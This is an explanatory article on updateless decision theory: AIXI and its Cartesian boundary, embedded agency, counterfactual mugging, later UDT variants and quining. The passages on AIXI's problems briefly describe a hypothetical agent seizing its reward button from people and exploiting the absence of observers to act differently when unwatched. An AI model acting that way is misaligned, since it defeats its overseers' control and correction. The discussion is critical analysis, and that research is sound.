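# Updateless decision theory and whether it places an agent inside its own world-model

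## What does it mean for an agent to reason from outside its own world-model?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. A decision theory is a rule for choosing among actions, given what the chooser wants and how likely each outcome is. Most formal versions place the chooser outside the world it reasons about, as a chess player sits outside the board. Dai started instead from an agent that is a computer program and may be running, perhaps in several copies, inside the worlds it considers. People who work on the subject disagree about whether this puts the agent inside its own model of the world, and their disagreement can be understood only by comparison with the older view that the agent stands outside the world.

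In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in inputs and produces outputs in pursuit of a goal. Its environment is whatever supplies those inputs and receives those outputs. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. A prior is the set of probabilities the agent gives to hypotheses about its environment before observing anything. As observations arrive, the agent shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted them. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an action with a one-in-four chance of a utility of 100, and otherwise 0, has an expected utility of 25. An agent following the standard rule of maximizing expected utility would choose it over a certain 20.

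### AIXI

The purest model built from these parts is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its hypotheses about the environment are computer programs, all of them, and its prior favours short ones: each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the ingredients to their owners. Epicurus taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Ockham that one should prefer the simplest. Ray Solomonoff turned the two maxims into a prior over programs, and Richard Bellman supplied the mathematics of planning over many steps. The whole agent fits on one line:

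$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a_k$ is the agent's action in cycle $k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the observation and numerical reward it receives in return, and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) describes the sums as an averaging process. The line is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of every program that would print a given string of observations and rewards if it received the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The square bracket holds the total reward from now on. The alternating sums and maxima then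 work backwards from the last cycle to the action due now, averaging over the possible observations and rewards in each cycle and choosing the best action.

In each cycle, AIXI receives an observation and a reward, then discards every program that would have printed anything else. It uses the remaining programs to find the plan with the highest expected total reward, outputs the plan's first action, and waits for the next input.

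A toy version has two buttons, A and B, a reward of 0 or 1 in each cycle, and only three programs. A 3-bit program rewards only B in every cycle, a 4-bit program rewards only A in every cycle, and a 6-bit program rewards only A in the first cycle and only B after that. Their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64, so the agent first presses B. If the reward is 0, that rules out the 3-bit program and leaves the other two with weights in a ratio of 4 to 1, or 80% and 20%. In the next cycle, the expected reward is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so the agent presses A. AIXI does the same with infinitely many programs.

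Hutter describes AIXI as apparently the first sound and complete theory of a universal optimal rational agent, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it as the upper bound on a formal measure of machine intelligence. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the simplicity prior, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

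AIXI is also uncomputable. No program can calculate that last sum, because no program can work out in general what every other program will eventually print. Hutter designed a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length $l$ and running time $t$, and takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ time per cycle. But the criticism that matters for UDT would still apply even if a computer could run the original AIXI.

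### Where the boundary lies

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, draws agent and environment as two separate Turing machines. One tape carries the agent's actions across to the environment and another carries observations and rewards back. Each machine does its own calculations on a private work tape, which the other can neither read nor write. This is a Cartesian boundary: a division, built into a formal model, between an agent and an environment that interact only through fixed input and output channels. (The name alludes to René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are distinct substances.)

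The formula contains the same division. In the expression $U(q, a_1\ldots a_m)$, the actions enter the program $q$ from outside, and the formula does not require any program to contain the process that produces them. The program returns a string of inputs to AIXI, which can change what AIXI predicts but never how it computes. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which also proves how one embedded variant of the agent can fail, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) likewise call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and does not suppose that the game is simulating him.

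The boundary between agent and environment leaves out the physical effects of the agent's thinking. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, imagines an agent in front of a box of prizes. It may take one prize, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take ten, for a reward of 10. Cracking the box requires a very long calculation, but the box contains a thermometer, and if the agent's hardware gets too hot, the prizes are destroyed and the reward is 0. The outcome therefore depends on the agent's thinking as well as its action. An environment of Hutter's type receives only the action, so it has to respond identically to an agent that overheated its hardware calculating the code and to one that guessed it.

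AIXI also has no hypothesis that describes a world containing a working AIXI, because every hypothesis it considers is a program and AIXI is not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies this to an AIXI that meets another AIXI. The true environment is then outside the class covered by the agent's prior, so the optimality guarantees no longer apply. Computable approximations have the same problem. Soares considers a predictor that examines only environments taking at most $t$ steps per turn. Examining them all takes the predictor more than $t$ steps per turn, so any world in which it runs must also take more than $t$ steps per turn, and the predictor gives every such world probability zero.

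The gap in size is separate from the Cartesian boundary, though the two are easy to confuse. Even if the class of hypotheses were enlarged to include machines as powerful as AIXI, each hypothesis would still take the agent's actions as inputs without explaining what produced them.

### Three symptoms

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) is an imagined debate between Rob Bensinger and Xia, a defender of AIXI. Developing arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger discusses three practical results that he thinks follow from AIXI reasoning from outside its own world-model: it would fail to foresee its own death, have preferences only about its own inputs, and not notice changes in its own hardware.

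The failure about death is called the anvil problem. Suppose someone ran AIXI on an impossibly fast computer inside a robot. AIXI could predict what a falling anvil does to a metal case, and it could learn from blueprints that the robot's case holds the computer that receives its camera's pictures. But none of its hypotheses identifies the computation choosing its actions with anything happening inside the case. So it might drop the anvil on the case to see what happens next. Bensinger doesn't guess what AIXI would expect to see. It might expect more of the laboratory, or a clearer view with the gritty camera lens out of the way.

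Bensinger calls the narrowness of AIXI's preferences preference solipsism. AIXI's formula maximises only total reward, which is part of its input. If AIXI worked out that a person delivers reward by pressing a button, it would do best to seize the button and stop anyone from taking it back. This would be a serious problem for the person, but not a mistake by AIXI's own standard. This behaviour is also weaker evidence about the boundary than the anvil is, because an agent can care about more than its inputs and still be just as Cartesian. One commenter pointed out that Alex Mennen had already described such an agent, a version of AIXI whose utility function covers states of the environment.

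AIXI cannot account for its own hardware because of the maxima in its formula. Each one, from $a_{k+1}$ to $a_m$, represents a later choice that AIXI makes itself, by the same rule and with its memory intact. This assumption is part of the equation, so evidence cannot change it. Xia proposes attaching a scanner that reads the states of the machine's transistors and feeds them to the agent as observations, so that it learns how its body works. Bensinger answers that the agent would then predict the scanner's readings very well but still plan as though nothing could corrupt its memories. It would also see no value in an upgrade, except as something that makes people give it reward.

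Defenders of AIXI can partly answer this objection. If damage to a chip turns every "left" into a "right", AIXI can treat the result as another computable environment, one in which the left button moves the right arm, and learn it as it would any other. This reply covers damage that changes the agent's actions after it has chosen them, but not damage that changes how well it thinks, because AIXI plans on the assumption that its future thinking will be perfect.

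### Is the anvil really AIXI's problem?

Several people who answered Bensinger on LessWrong thought he had misidentified the problem. They argued that any agent that learns by trial and error is in danger when some errors are irreversible. An agent that has never encountered an anvil does not know what anvils do, whether or not it has a model of itself. One commenter said his own children would have been maimed or killed by such mistakes if their parents had not watched over them. On this view, the ordinary remedy is to give the agent some prior knowledge or supervise it while it learns. Xia suggests small punishments that grow as the robot nears a cliff edge, and expects a reasoner as good as AIXI to generalise from eight deadly things to a ninth.

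Bensinger raises three objections to the training scheme. First, it teaches the agent what its trainers consider deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. Second, the agent may assign some probability to a huge reward at the bottom of the cliff and decide that a jump is worth the small punishment. Third, the agent will notice that punishments come only when a hand is near the button, which gives it a reason to try the cliff edge when nobody is there.

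His answer to the general point is better. People don't learn about death by trial and error. They see others die, assume they are the same sort of thing, and conclude that they can die too. AIXI can watch an identical robot being crushed, but this does not interrupt its own inputs, and it has no hypothesis in which the two are alike in the relevant way. A commenter suggested a way around even this problem. Several AIXI*tl* machines would share a room with mirrors and cameras, and each would read the others' streams of observations and rewards. After long enough, the shortest program that accounts for all the streams might be one that generates them all in the same way. An anvil would then be dropped on one machine, and the rest would read the garbage it output.

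That experiment might well produce a machine that keeps away from anvils. The machine would have learned a correlation between anvils and bad input, which is enough to protect it from this danger and perhaps from others like it.

The other defence is that death needs no special treatment, because an agent can model it as an endless, fixed null input, such as a black screen with the lowest reward. Bensinger had anticipated a version of this, in which the designer adds a DEATH symbol and deletes every hypothesis that predicts anything else after it. He objected that AIXI favours shorter programs, and a program that reproduces everything seen so far and then prints DEATH for ever is longer than some program that reproduces the same history and carries on. AIXI would therefore never strongly expect the symbol before seeing it.

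Two years later, Hutter and two colleagues gave the defence a mathematical form in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016). Some programs in AIXI's prior stop printing at some point, so the probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next inputs can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, meaning that no further input comes. They then prove that an agent maximising expected reward behaves exactly as it would if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. So the claim that AIXI has no hypothesis on which its experience ends is false of the agent as Hutter defined it.

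Under this equivalence, death is the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, so an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever it has a better option. Subtracting 1 from every reward would normally leave an agent's choices unchanged, but here it makes death the best possible outcome. If every reward is then negative, the same agent seeks death.

Learning is where the defence runs out. Take an environment that kills the agent with probability 10% in every cycle, and compare it with a harmless twin that gives the same inputs in the same proportions and never kills. Each cycle that AIXI survives is something the harmless twin predicted with certainty and the true environment with probability 0.9. The odds on the true environment therefore shrink by a factor of 0.9 each time, to about an eighth of their starting value after 20 cycles and about a two-hundredth after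 50. Only the agent's death could push them back up, and the agent learns nothing from that. Martin and colleagues prove the general result: along the course of action it actually takes, AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying goes to zero, whatever the true risk. (It can go on expecting death from actions it has never tried. An AIXI that has always stayed back from the cliff may still think the jump fatal.)

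So AIXI can represent the end of its inputs, and with suitable rewards it will try to prevent it. But it estimates the danger from its record of survival, which is bound to be reassuring. A person who has crossed a rotten bridge fifty times can still examine the planks and see that the bridge will not hold much longer. AIXI would treat the condition of the planks like any other evidence about future inputs, and it has no hypothesis in which its own computation depends on them.

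### Bridge hypotheses and naturalized induction

Bensinger argued that AIXI lacks a kind of belief called a bridge hypothesis, a rule linking physical states of a modelled world to the agent's experiences or internal states. His earlier post, *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, explains the idea with an imaginary agent named Cai, which sees a sequence of colours (cyan, yellow and magenta) and has to predict the next. Cai supposes that it is the central tile in a three-by-three grid of black, white or grey tiles, and that each colour it sees indicates the state of one of the four tiles next to it.

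Two theories fit what Cai has seen. In the first, black tiles always look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta, but the laws by which tiles change are fairly complicated. In the second, the laws are very simple, but a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as a black one would. The theories disagree about the present state of the grid and about which colours Cai will see next. To choose between them, Cai has to weigh the simplicity of the physics against the simplicity of the bridge, the rules that link tiles to the colours Cai sees. If there were no limit on a bridge's complexity, an agent could explain a complex experience by supposing that the universe is a single apricot, with a special rule tying each atom to some part of the experience. An agent that always chose the simplest possible bridge would conclude that the physical world consists of objects shaped like its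 own sensations.

AIXI takes the link between its experience and the world as an axiom. It assumes that it experiences whatever the environment program prints on the output tape, and however uncertain it is about the program, it never questions this assumption. A bridge hypothesis in Bensinger's sense may also tie an agent's decisions to the hardware that computes them. An agent would need that belief to see what is wrong with dropping an anvil on the hardware.

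Naturalized induction is the problem of forming and weighing hypotheses about a world that contains the reasoner's own computation. Nobody had solved it when Bensinger wrote, and a year later Soares could only list what a proper statement of the problem would need. It would need a set of possible environments for a given algorithm, presumably those that contain it, but nobody could define what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. It would also need a way to score the agent's success when the environment can alter the agent, and a simplicity prior over possible realities, which may differ from a prior over programs that print observations. Xia objects, with some justification, that "be more naturalistic" is a slogan rather than an algorithm, and that the alternative might prove worse than AIXI once somebody wrote it down. Bensinger grants that the worry is reasonable, but he is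 optimistic because humans are physical reasoners and don't usually drop anvils on their own heads.

The wider name for the subject is now embedded agency. An embedded agent is a part of the world it reasons about and consists of the same material. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind, with Emmy, who is playing real life. They give four features of agents like Emmy:

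- They have no well-defined input and output channels.
- They are smaller than their environment.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves.
- Their parts are similar to those of the environment.

AIXI has none of these features. Demski and Garrabrant add that the four are entangled. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain other copies of it, making it unclear which outputs are the agent's own. Emmy's difficulty starts before she has built any model of the world. Alexei can try different inputs to a function and keep the best, but Emmy's choice is itself a fact about the world she is in, and she makes only one, so it is not obvious what it means for her to compare it with the others. Some of Bensinger's readers suggested Dai's theory to him as a way out of the whole problem, but that theory begins with this comparison.

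## How does updateless decision theory choose an action?

Dai's agent compares its possible actions by asking what would logically follow if its program returned each possible output. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code, S (which a programming technique called quining can supply), and a string of bits, X, that holds all its memories and sense data. It has to choose an output string, Y. It can't choose Y by running S, because the question is what S should be.

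If S returns Y on input X instead of another string Z, every program that calls S with input X receives Y, and anyone who knows such a program can work out how this changes the rest of its run. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y. The logical consequences of Y are a wider class that also includes effects on programs that never call S, such as an accurate predictor of S. If another program always gives the same output as S for the same input, choosing an output for S also chooses that program's output. The choice can also affect a program that returns only the first bit of S's output, or one that agrees with S on only some inputs.

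Dai connects programs to physical consequences by treating the universe as a program that runs S, the agent's program, somewhere inside it. The execution of this world-program represents a whole possible universe, including the agent. The world-program computes the agent's actions as it runs, whereas AIXI's hypotheses take those actions as inputs.

The agent doesn't know which program its universe is, so it has a list of them, P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub> and so on. The complete record of what one of them does from start to finish is its execution history. The agent's utility function gives a number to each combination of histories, one history per program. If the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in the others, this simplifies to a weight for each program and a separate utility function for each program's history. The weights then do the job of a prior. (Which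 programs belong on the list, and with what weights, is a problem of its own.)

### The formula

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates Dai's rule in tidier notation:

$$EU_X(Y) := \sum_{E\in\mathcal{E}} M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

$EU_X(Y)$ is the expected utility of returning $Y$ on input $X$. $E$ is one combination of execution histories, $\langle E_1, E_2, \ldots\rangle$, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all combinations that are possible as far as the agent or its programmers know. $U(E)$ is the utility of that combination. $M(X,Y,E)$ is the probability that the world-programs would produce the histories in $E$ if the algorithm returned $Y$ on input $X$. For any $X$ and $Y$, these probabilities add up to 1. The agent computes $EU_X(Y)$ for every candidate $Y$ and returns the $Y$ with the highest value.

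$M$ is the mathematical intuition module, Dai's placeholder for whatever procedure gives the agent probabilities for the logical consequences of its output. The agent needs probabilities because no realistic agent can run a universe to the end, even though a world-program is fixed code that can run only one way once S's output is settled. The agent therefore has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what it knows but that it hasn't computed. How to handle logical uncertainty was an open problem in 2009, and Dai assumed a subroutine that does it. He was also unsure that maximising expected utility is the right response to uncertainty about mathematics, and offered that part of the rule as a temporary measure. McAllister adds that the formalism doesn't specify how much of the world-programs' code $M$ can read.

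S is a fixed program that returns only one output on input X. For every other candidate output, $M$ has to give the probability of what would happen if S returned it, even though S does not.

The theory is updateless because the agent chooses by expected utility under its prior, without first conditioning that prior on what it has observed. Unlike AIXI, Dai's agent keeps all its world-programs at their original weights when it receives an input X, and uses X only to find the places where its output will make a difference. Many world-programs never call S with input X and don't depend in any other way on what S returns there. Each of them adds the same amount to the total for every candidate Y, so the agent can ignore them when comparing totals. But some world-programs may depend on what S returns on X even though the agent never observes X in them, and the agent has to count those.

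### Counterfactual mugging

A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows the difference this makes. Omega, a very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives the agent $10,000 if so. The agent has $100 and knows the rules. The coin has landed heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

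Dai writes the story as a short world-program that takes the result of the toss as its argument. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts 100 from the balance if S agrees to pay. On tails, it runs Omega's prediction program, which examines S and forecasts what S would return on "heads", and it adds 10,000 to the balance if the forecast is that S would pay. Heads and tails each have a weight of one half, and utility is simply the final balance. If the forecast is always right, the sums are:

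| S's output on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

So Dai's agent pays. An agent that updated first would set the probability of tails to zero, compare a balance of 0 with a balance of 100, and refuse.

Omega doesn't have to predict perfectly. Dai says only that paying must make a favourable forecast more likely by a sufficiently large margin, which can be calculated from the payoffs. Paying costs 100 in half the cases, or 50 on average. Each percentage point it adds to the chance of a favourable forecast gains 1% of 10,000 in the other half of the cases, which is also 50 on average. Paying is therefore worthwhile if it adds more than one percentage point. A predictor that is right 51% of the time, whichever way the agent would choose, is accurate enough, because paying then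 raises the chance of a favourable forecast from 49% to 51%.

Before the toss, the agent that refuses would have agreed that paying is the better plan, by the same 5,050 to 100. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this reversal dynamic inconsistency and gives it as the main reason for wanting a new theory. Agents that follow either of the two standard theories are inconsistent in this way, because they refuse once they have seen heads. Causal decision theory assesses an action by what it causes, and evidential decision theory assesses it by what one should expect on learning that one had taken it. An agent that can foresee its refusal and can edit its own code has a reason to edit it before the coin lands.

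An obvious objection is that the agent who pays on heads loses $100 and never gets anything for it. This is true, but UDT's case for paying rests on the average over both results of the toss. That case won't persuade someone who thinks a result known not to have happened should be ignored. The LessWrong page also mentions a way for an updating agent to reach the same answer. Omega's forecast may involve simulating the agent, and an agent that thinks it might be the simulation has an ordinary reason to pay.

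Prediction also matters in more familiar settings. Suppose Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Under standard game theory, she should let it go, since revenge would now only hurt her. But Bob would have left her alone if he had known that she carries out her threats. Under UDT, it is rational for Alice to be someone who carries out threats, provided that few people steal from such people, because she will rarely have to take revenge.

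### How ordinary learning comes back

Dai gives a second example to show that an agent that never updates can still learn. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. The agent's score then changes by the base-2 logarithm of that probability if the ball is red, or of one minus that probability if it is white. Scores are zero or negative, and a confident mistake lowers the score sharply. The world-program takes a number that encodes one of the 10! (about 3.6 million) orders in which the balls can come out, and before each draw it calls S with the list of colours so far.

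Take the moment after one red ball. Half of all the orders begin with red, and in the other half the world-program never calls S with this input, so the agent can ignore them. Four of the nine remaining balls are red, so the next ball is red in 4/9 of the orders that are left. The agent therefore looks for the probability $p$ that maximises

$$\tfrac{4}{9}\log_2 p+\tfrac{5}{9}\log_2(1-p),$$

and the maximum is at $p=4/9$. A Bayesian who updated on the first draw would give the same number. The agent has arrived at it by asking which output has the best average score over every order, at the original weights.

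In Dai's sample run, the colours come out red, red, white, white, then three reds and three whites. The predicted probability of red starts at 0.5, then goes to 0.444, 0.375, 0.429, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, and stays at zero once no reds are left. The final score is −7.977. Any other order would give the same score, because all 252 possible colour sequences are equally likely and the base-2 logarithm of 1/252 is −7.977.

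In the urn example, the agent's output after seeing one red ball has no effect if the first ball is white, whereas in counterfactual mugging its output on "heads" determines how much it wins on tails. Conditioning on an observation is a shortcut that gives the right answer in cases like the urn, and Dai's agent behaves like a Bayesian wherever that shortcut works.

### Two copies and a bug

Dai mentions a cruder way for S to find its predictions in the urn game, which is to generate random functions from histories to predictions, score each one, and keep the best. This method searches over policies, which map every possible input to an output, while the formula considers one input at a time. In February 2010, Dai published a counterexample to his earlier assumption that choosing the best output for each input would automatically produce the best policy.

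Omega copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and if they choose the same, neither gets anything. The agent's utility is the total number of dollars the copies receive, either 20 or 0.

Copy 1 considers what would happen if S returned A on input 1. That depends on what S returns on input 2, which the supposition doesn't specify. If copy 1's mathematical intuition module assumes that two copies of one program will do the same thing, both options look worthless. If the module assigns even odds to the other copy's choice, both options have an expected utility of 10. The options tie in either case, and because the copies run the same code, they break the tie in the same way, perhaps by taking the option that comes first alphabetically. Both then choose A and get nothing.

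The 2010 revision, UDT1.1, maximises over policies instead. In McAllister's notation,

$$EU(f) := \sum_{E\in\mathcal{E}} M(f,E)\,U(E),$$

where $f$ is a policy and $M(f,E)$ is the probability that the world-programs would run as $E$ describes if the algorithm implemented $f$. The agent finds the policy $f^*$ with the highest total and then, on input X, returns $f^*(X)$. The calculation doesn't use X at all until this last step, so the agent need do it only once.

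The numbered copies have four policies to consider. "A on 1, A on 2" and "B on 1, B on 2" are each worth 0, and the two mixed policies are each worth 20. Both copies still break the tie between the mixed policies in the same way, but now that helps them. If the alphabetical rule selects "A on 1, B on 2", each copy looks up its number, and copy 1 returns A while copy 2 returns B.

The numbers on the copies are essential to this example. Eight years earlier, Dai (2002), in *SSA and game theory*, described a puzzle in which two copies must choose between two options without knowing which copy they are. Because their inputs are identical, they can only choose alike (leaving randomising aside), so the question was which option both would choose. Dai observed that both matching choices might be stable, meaning that neither copy would gain by switching alone, and that the copies could agree on the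 better one, either in advance or tacitly.

The original UDT, now called UDT1.0, can also get stuck on a stable but inferior choice. In an example from the LessWrong page, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The person also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. Suppose the agent treats its other answer as independent, with a probability $q$ of being $20. Asking for $20 is then worth $20q$ and asking for $10 is worth $10(1-q)$, so the agent asks for $10 whenever $q$ is below one third. It would do the same had the coin landed the other way, which makes its low estimate of $q$ correct, whereas UDT1.1 always takes the $20.

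*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives a general result of this kind for causal decision theory. The agent is unsure which of several points in a problem it is at, and it chooses its action at one point assuming it follows a certain policy at the others. If it divides its belief among the points by a particular rule, and the action at every point comes directly from the policy, it will stick with a policy exactly when no small shift towards another action would raise expected utility. The best policy always meets this condition, but so can a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall, such as always asking for $10.

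### Would a better intuition have been enough?

McAllister argued on LessWrong that the numbered copies don't require a new theory, because UDT1.0 leaves $M$ open and one can supply an $M$ that handles the case. For example, $M$ could assign probability 1 to the copies differing if copy 1 returns A and matching if copy 1 returns B. It could also assign probability 1 to the copies matching if copy 2 returns A and differing if copy 2 returns B. Copy 1 then chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, so both get their money.

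Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, called this cheating. He argued that a freely chosen $M$ can make the agent do anything, including the worst thing possible, so the existence of an $M$ that makes it win explains nothing. McAllister replied with three conditions that don't mention the right answer. First, $M$ must make its predictions with certainty. Second, the agent must get the utility it expects from the output it chooses. Third, if someone directly changed the program's output on one input and left the other alone, the result must be what $M$ predicted for the changed output. He checked all the cases and found that only two versions of $M$ meet these conditions, one for each of the mixed policies.

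The argument works for that game, but it doesn't carry over to the choice between $10 and $20. An $M$ that is certain the other answer will be $10 meets all three conditions, and its agent walks away with half of what it could have had. McAllister himself was not optimistic that his conditions would be enough in general. Nesov had a further objection even in the original game. $M$ is supposed to be a general algorithm that works from the world-programs, and nothing in the world-program favours one mixed policy over the other, so a sound $M$ ought to be unsure which of them the agent will follow. (He allowed that a slight tilt one way might be enough to settle it.)

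Whether UDT1.0 fails can thus depend on $M$. In a later forum discussion, contributors considered a game in which an experimenter tells each of two players which of two buttons to press. They each win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. An agent that assigns probabilities to the other player's behaviour has no trouble choosing, because obeying is better whatever the other does, unless it thinks that its own obedience makes the other's less likely. An agent that acts only on what it can prove cannot decide, because its own obedience doesn't guarantee a particular payoff. But it can prove that the policy "always obey" yields $500.

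Nesov had the stronger argument, since nobody could say how to build an $M$ of the required kind. UDT1.1 needs a less capable $M$. The agent supposes a whole policy, which includes both copies' outputs, so $M$ only has to work out what the world-program does with them. An earlier version of the LessWrong reference page notes that functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed along similar lines, doesn't include this change.

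The revision also has a limit, which Dai himself pointed out. In his example, two agents have the same code but different preferences, and both get nothing if they choose alike. If they choose differently, one gets 4 and the other gets 5, depending on who chose what. There is no longer a single utility function for ranking the policies, and Dai could see no principled way for the agents to decide.

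### The price of a whole policy

A policy specifies an action for every possible history of observations. Suppose there are two possible observations and two possible actions. An agent that acts three times, the first time before it has observed anything, has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible histories and therefore 2^7 = 128 policies. An agent that acts five times has more than two billion policies, and for one that acts ten times, the number of policies has 308 digits. Without further assumptions, there is no general way to shorten the search, because for any policy one can invent a world that rewards the agent for following it exactly and punishes every departure from it.

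One early response, proposed in Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), was to choose the policy quickly. The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the rough probabilities to choose a policy, which specifies how to use the results of a longer run. Demski shows that this handles several of the standard problems but doubts that it offers the kind of insight a real solution would.

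The most sustained attempt to reduce the computation UDT requires is UDT1.01, a series of posts that a researcher writing as Diffractor began in March 2024. In Diffractor's version, the agent improves its policy through small changes until no small change helps, rather than searching for the best policy. To make this feasible, he assumes that doubling a small change in an action's probability doubles its effect on the probability of a later observation. The agent can then estimate the influence of an action in one situation without first fixing what it would do in all the others. It still has to track how its behaviour in each situation affects every other situation, which takes about two million numbers with two observations, two actions and ten steps.

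Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)*, cuts this to about two thousand. The agent tracks only how its behaviour in each future situation affects its current expected utility. For example, it may believe that refusing to reveal secrets, even when revealing one looks like a good idea, raises its expected utility, without knowing on which occasions refusing will help. Part of the idea comes from Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that plan for the worst case among a set of environments. After an observation, such an agent records how likely it was to reach its present situation and the utility it expected if it did not. The number of quantities the agent tracks still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Grouping similar situations together could reduce this to polynomial growth, but Diffractor doesn't know a principled way to group them.

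The agent's own thinking adds a further difficulty, because the results of a long calculation can change what it does, just as observations do. The agent can't plan a response to every possible result without doing more calculation, which brings more results. UDT1.01 therefore lets the agent react to its conclusions as it reaches them, and specifies whose beliefs it should use. The agent judges an action's effects on the future by its present beliefs. It judges effects on the past, which arise when something has predicted the action, by the beliefs of the earlier self that the prediction affects. It judges effects on other branches, as in counterfactual mugging, by deferring to the latest self that didn't yet know how the coin would fall. A fourth term corrects for cases where the earlier self expected the later one to overlook the special power of early commitments. These rules don't bind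 the agent absolutely, so it may break a promise that once seemed worth a life if it finds that far more is now at stake.

UDT1.01 needs less computation than UDT1.1, but an agent that improves its policy by small steps can stop at the same inferior choices that trapped UDT1.0, which UDT1.1 had avoided. In the coin game with the simulated twin, if the agent starts out unlikely to ask for $20 on either side of the coin, each step makes it less likely still, and it ends up with $10. Diffractor accepts this to get an algorithm that someone might one day run. He also reports that he could not plug a logical inductor directly into UDT1.01, and that the proof of its optimality needs strong assumptions. He planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but the list on LessWrong, which runs to February 2026, contains only the first five, the last from April 2024.

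Since then, some work on UDT has shifted from the difficulty of choosing a policy to the danger of choosing one too early. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a page Demski last edited in May 2026, says that UDT works well on well-defined problems with high prior probability, but that in some senses it does not learn. The proposals on the page let the agent change some of its probabilities with experience without updating on all of that experience.

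## How can a program reason about a world that contains its own code?

Dai's agent knows its own source code and reasons about world-programs that may contain that code. This looks circular, but logicians have known a way around the problem since the 1930s. The problem is that a program can't store its whole text as a passage inside that text, because the passage would have to be as long as the program. A map showing everything in the country where it was kept would have the same trouble, because it would have to show itself, with a smaller map on that map, and so on without end.

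### Self-description without a regress

A program doesn't have to store its own text, because it can calculate it. The method also works in English:

> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes the instruction itself. The quoted phrase contains no copy of itself, but the writer uses it twice, once as plain words and once as a quotation.

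Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, and the technique is quining. Here is a quine in the language Python:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first part stores a template under the name `c`. The second part replaces the `%r` in the template with the template's own text, in quotation marks, and turns the double `%%` into a single `%`. The result is an exact copy of the whole line.

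A program can do more with its own text than print it. This one measures its own length:

```
c = 'c = %r; me = c %% c; print(len(me))'; me = c % c; print(len(me))
```

When the program reaches its last instruction, `me` holds the whole line, so the program prints 69, the number of characters in that line. A programmer could replace the last instruction with any other calculation, including a search for the best action, and change the template to match.

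The general result is the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in two lines of a short note in 1938. For any task that a computer can perform on the text of a program and some further input, there is a program that performs that task on its own text and that input. *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) describes eighteen applications of the theorem.

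*Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) gives a short proof. It uses a program F that takes the text of any program M and outputs the text of a new program, R. R first runs M on M's own text, then performs the task, A, on the output. When F is given its own text, the R it produces begins by running F on F's text. That step outputs R's own text, so R has its text before it starts on A. R computes its own description during the first part of its run. As Fenner points out, no machine starts with its own description, so the regress never begins.

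An agent that knows its world's source code needs slightly more, since it needs both its own code and the world's code, which contains it. Fenner also proves a two-program version of the theorem, which goes back to the logician Raymond Smullyan and lets each program obtain the text of both.

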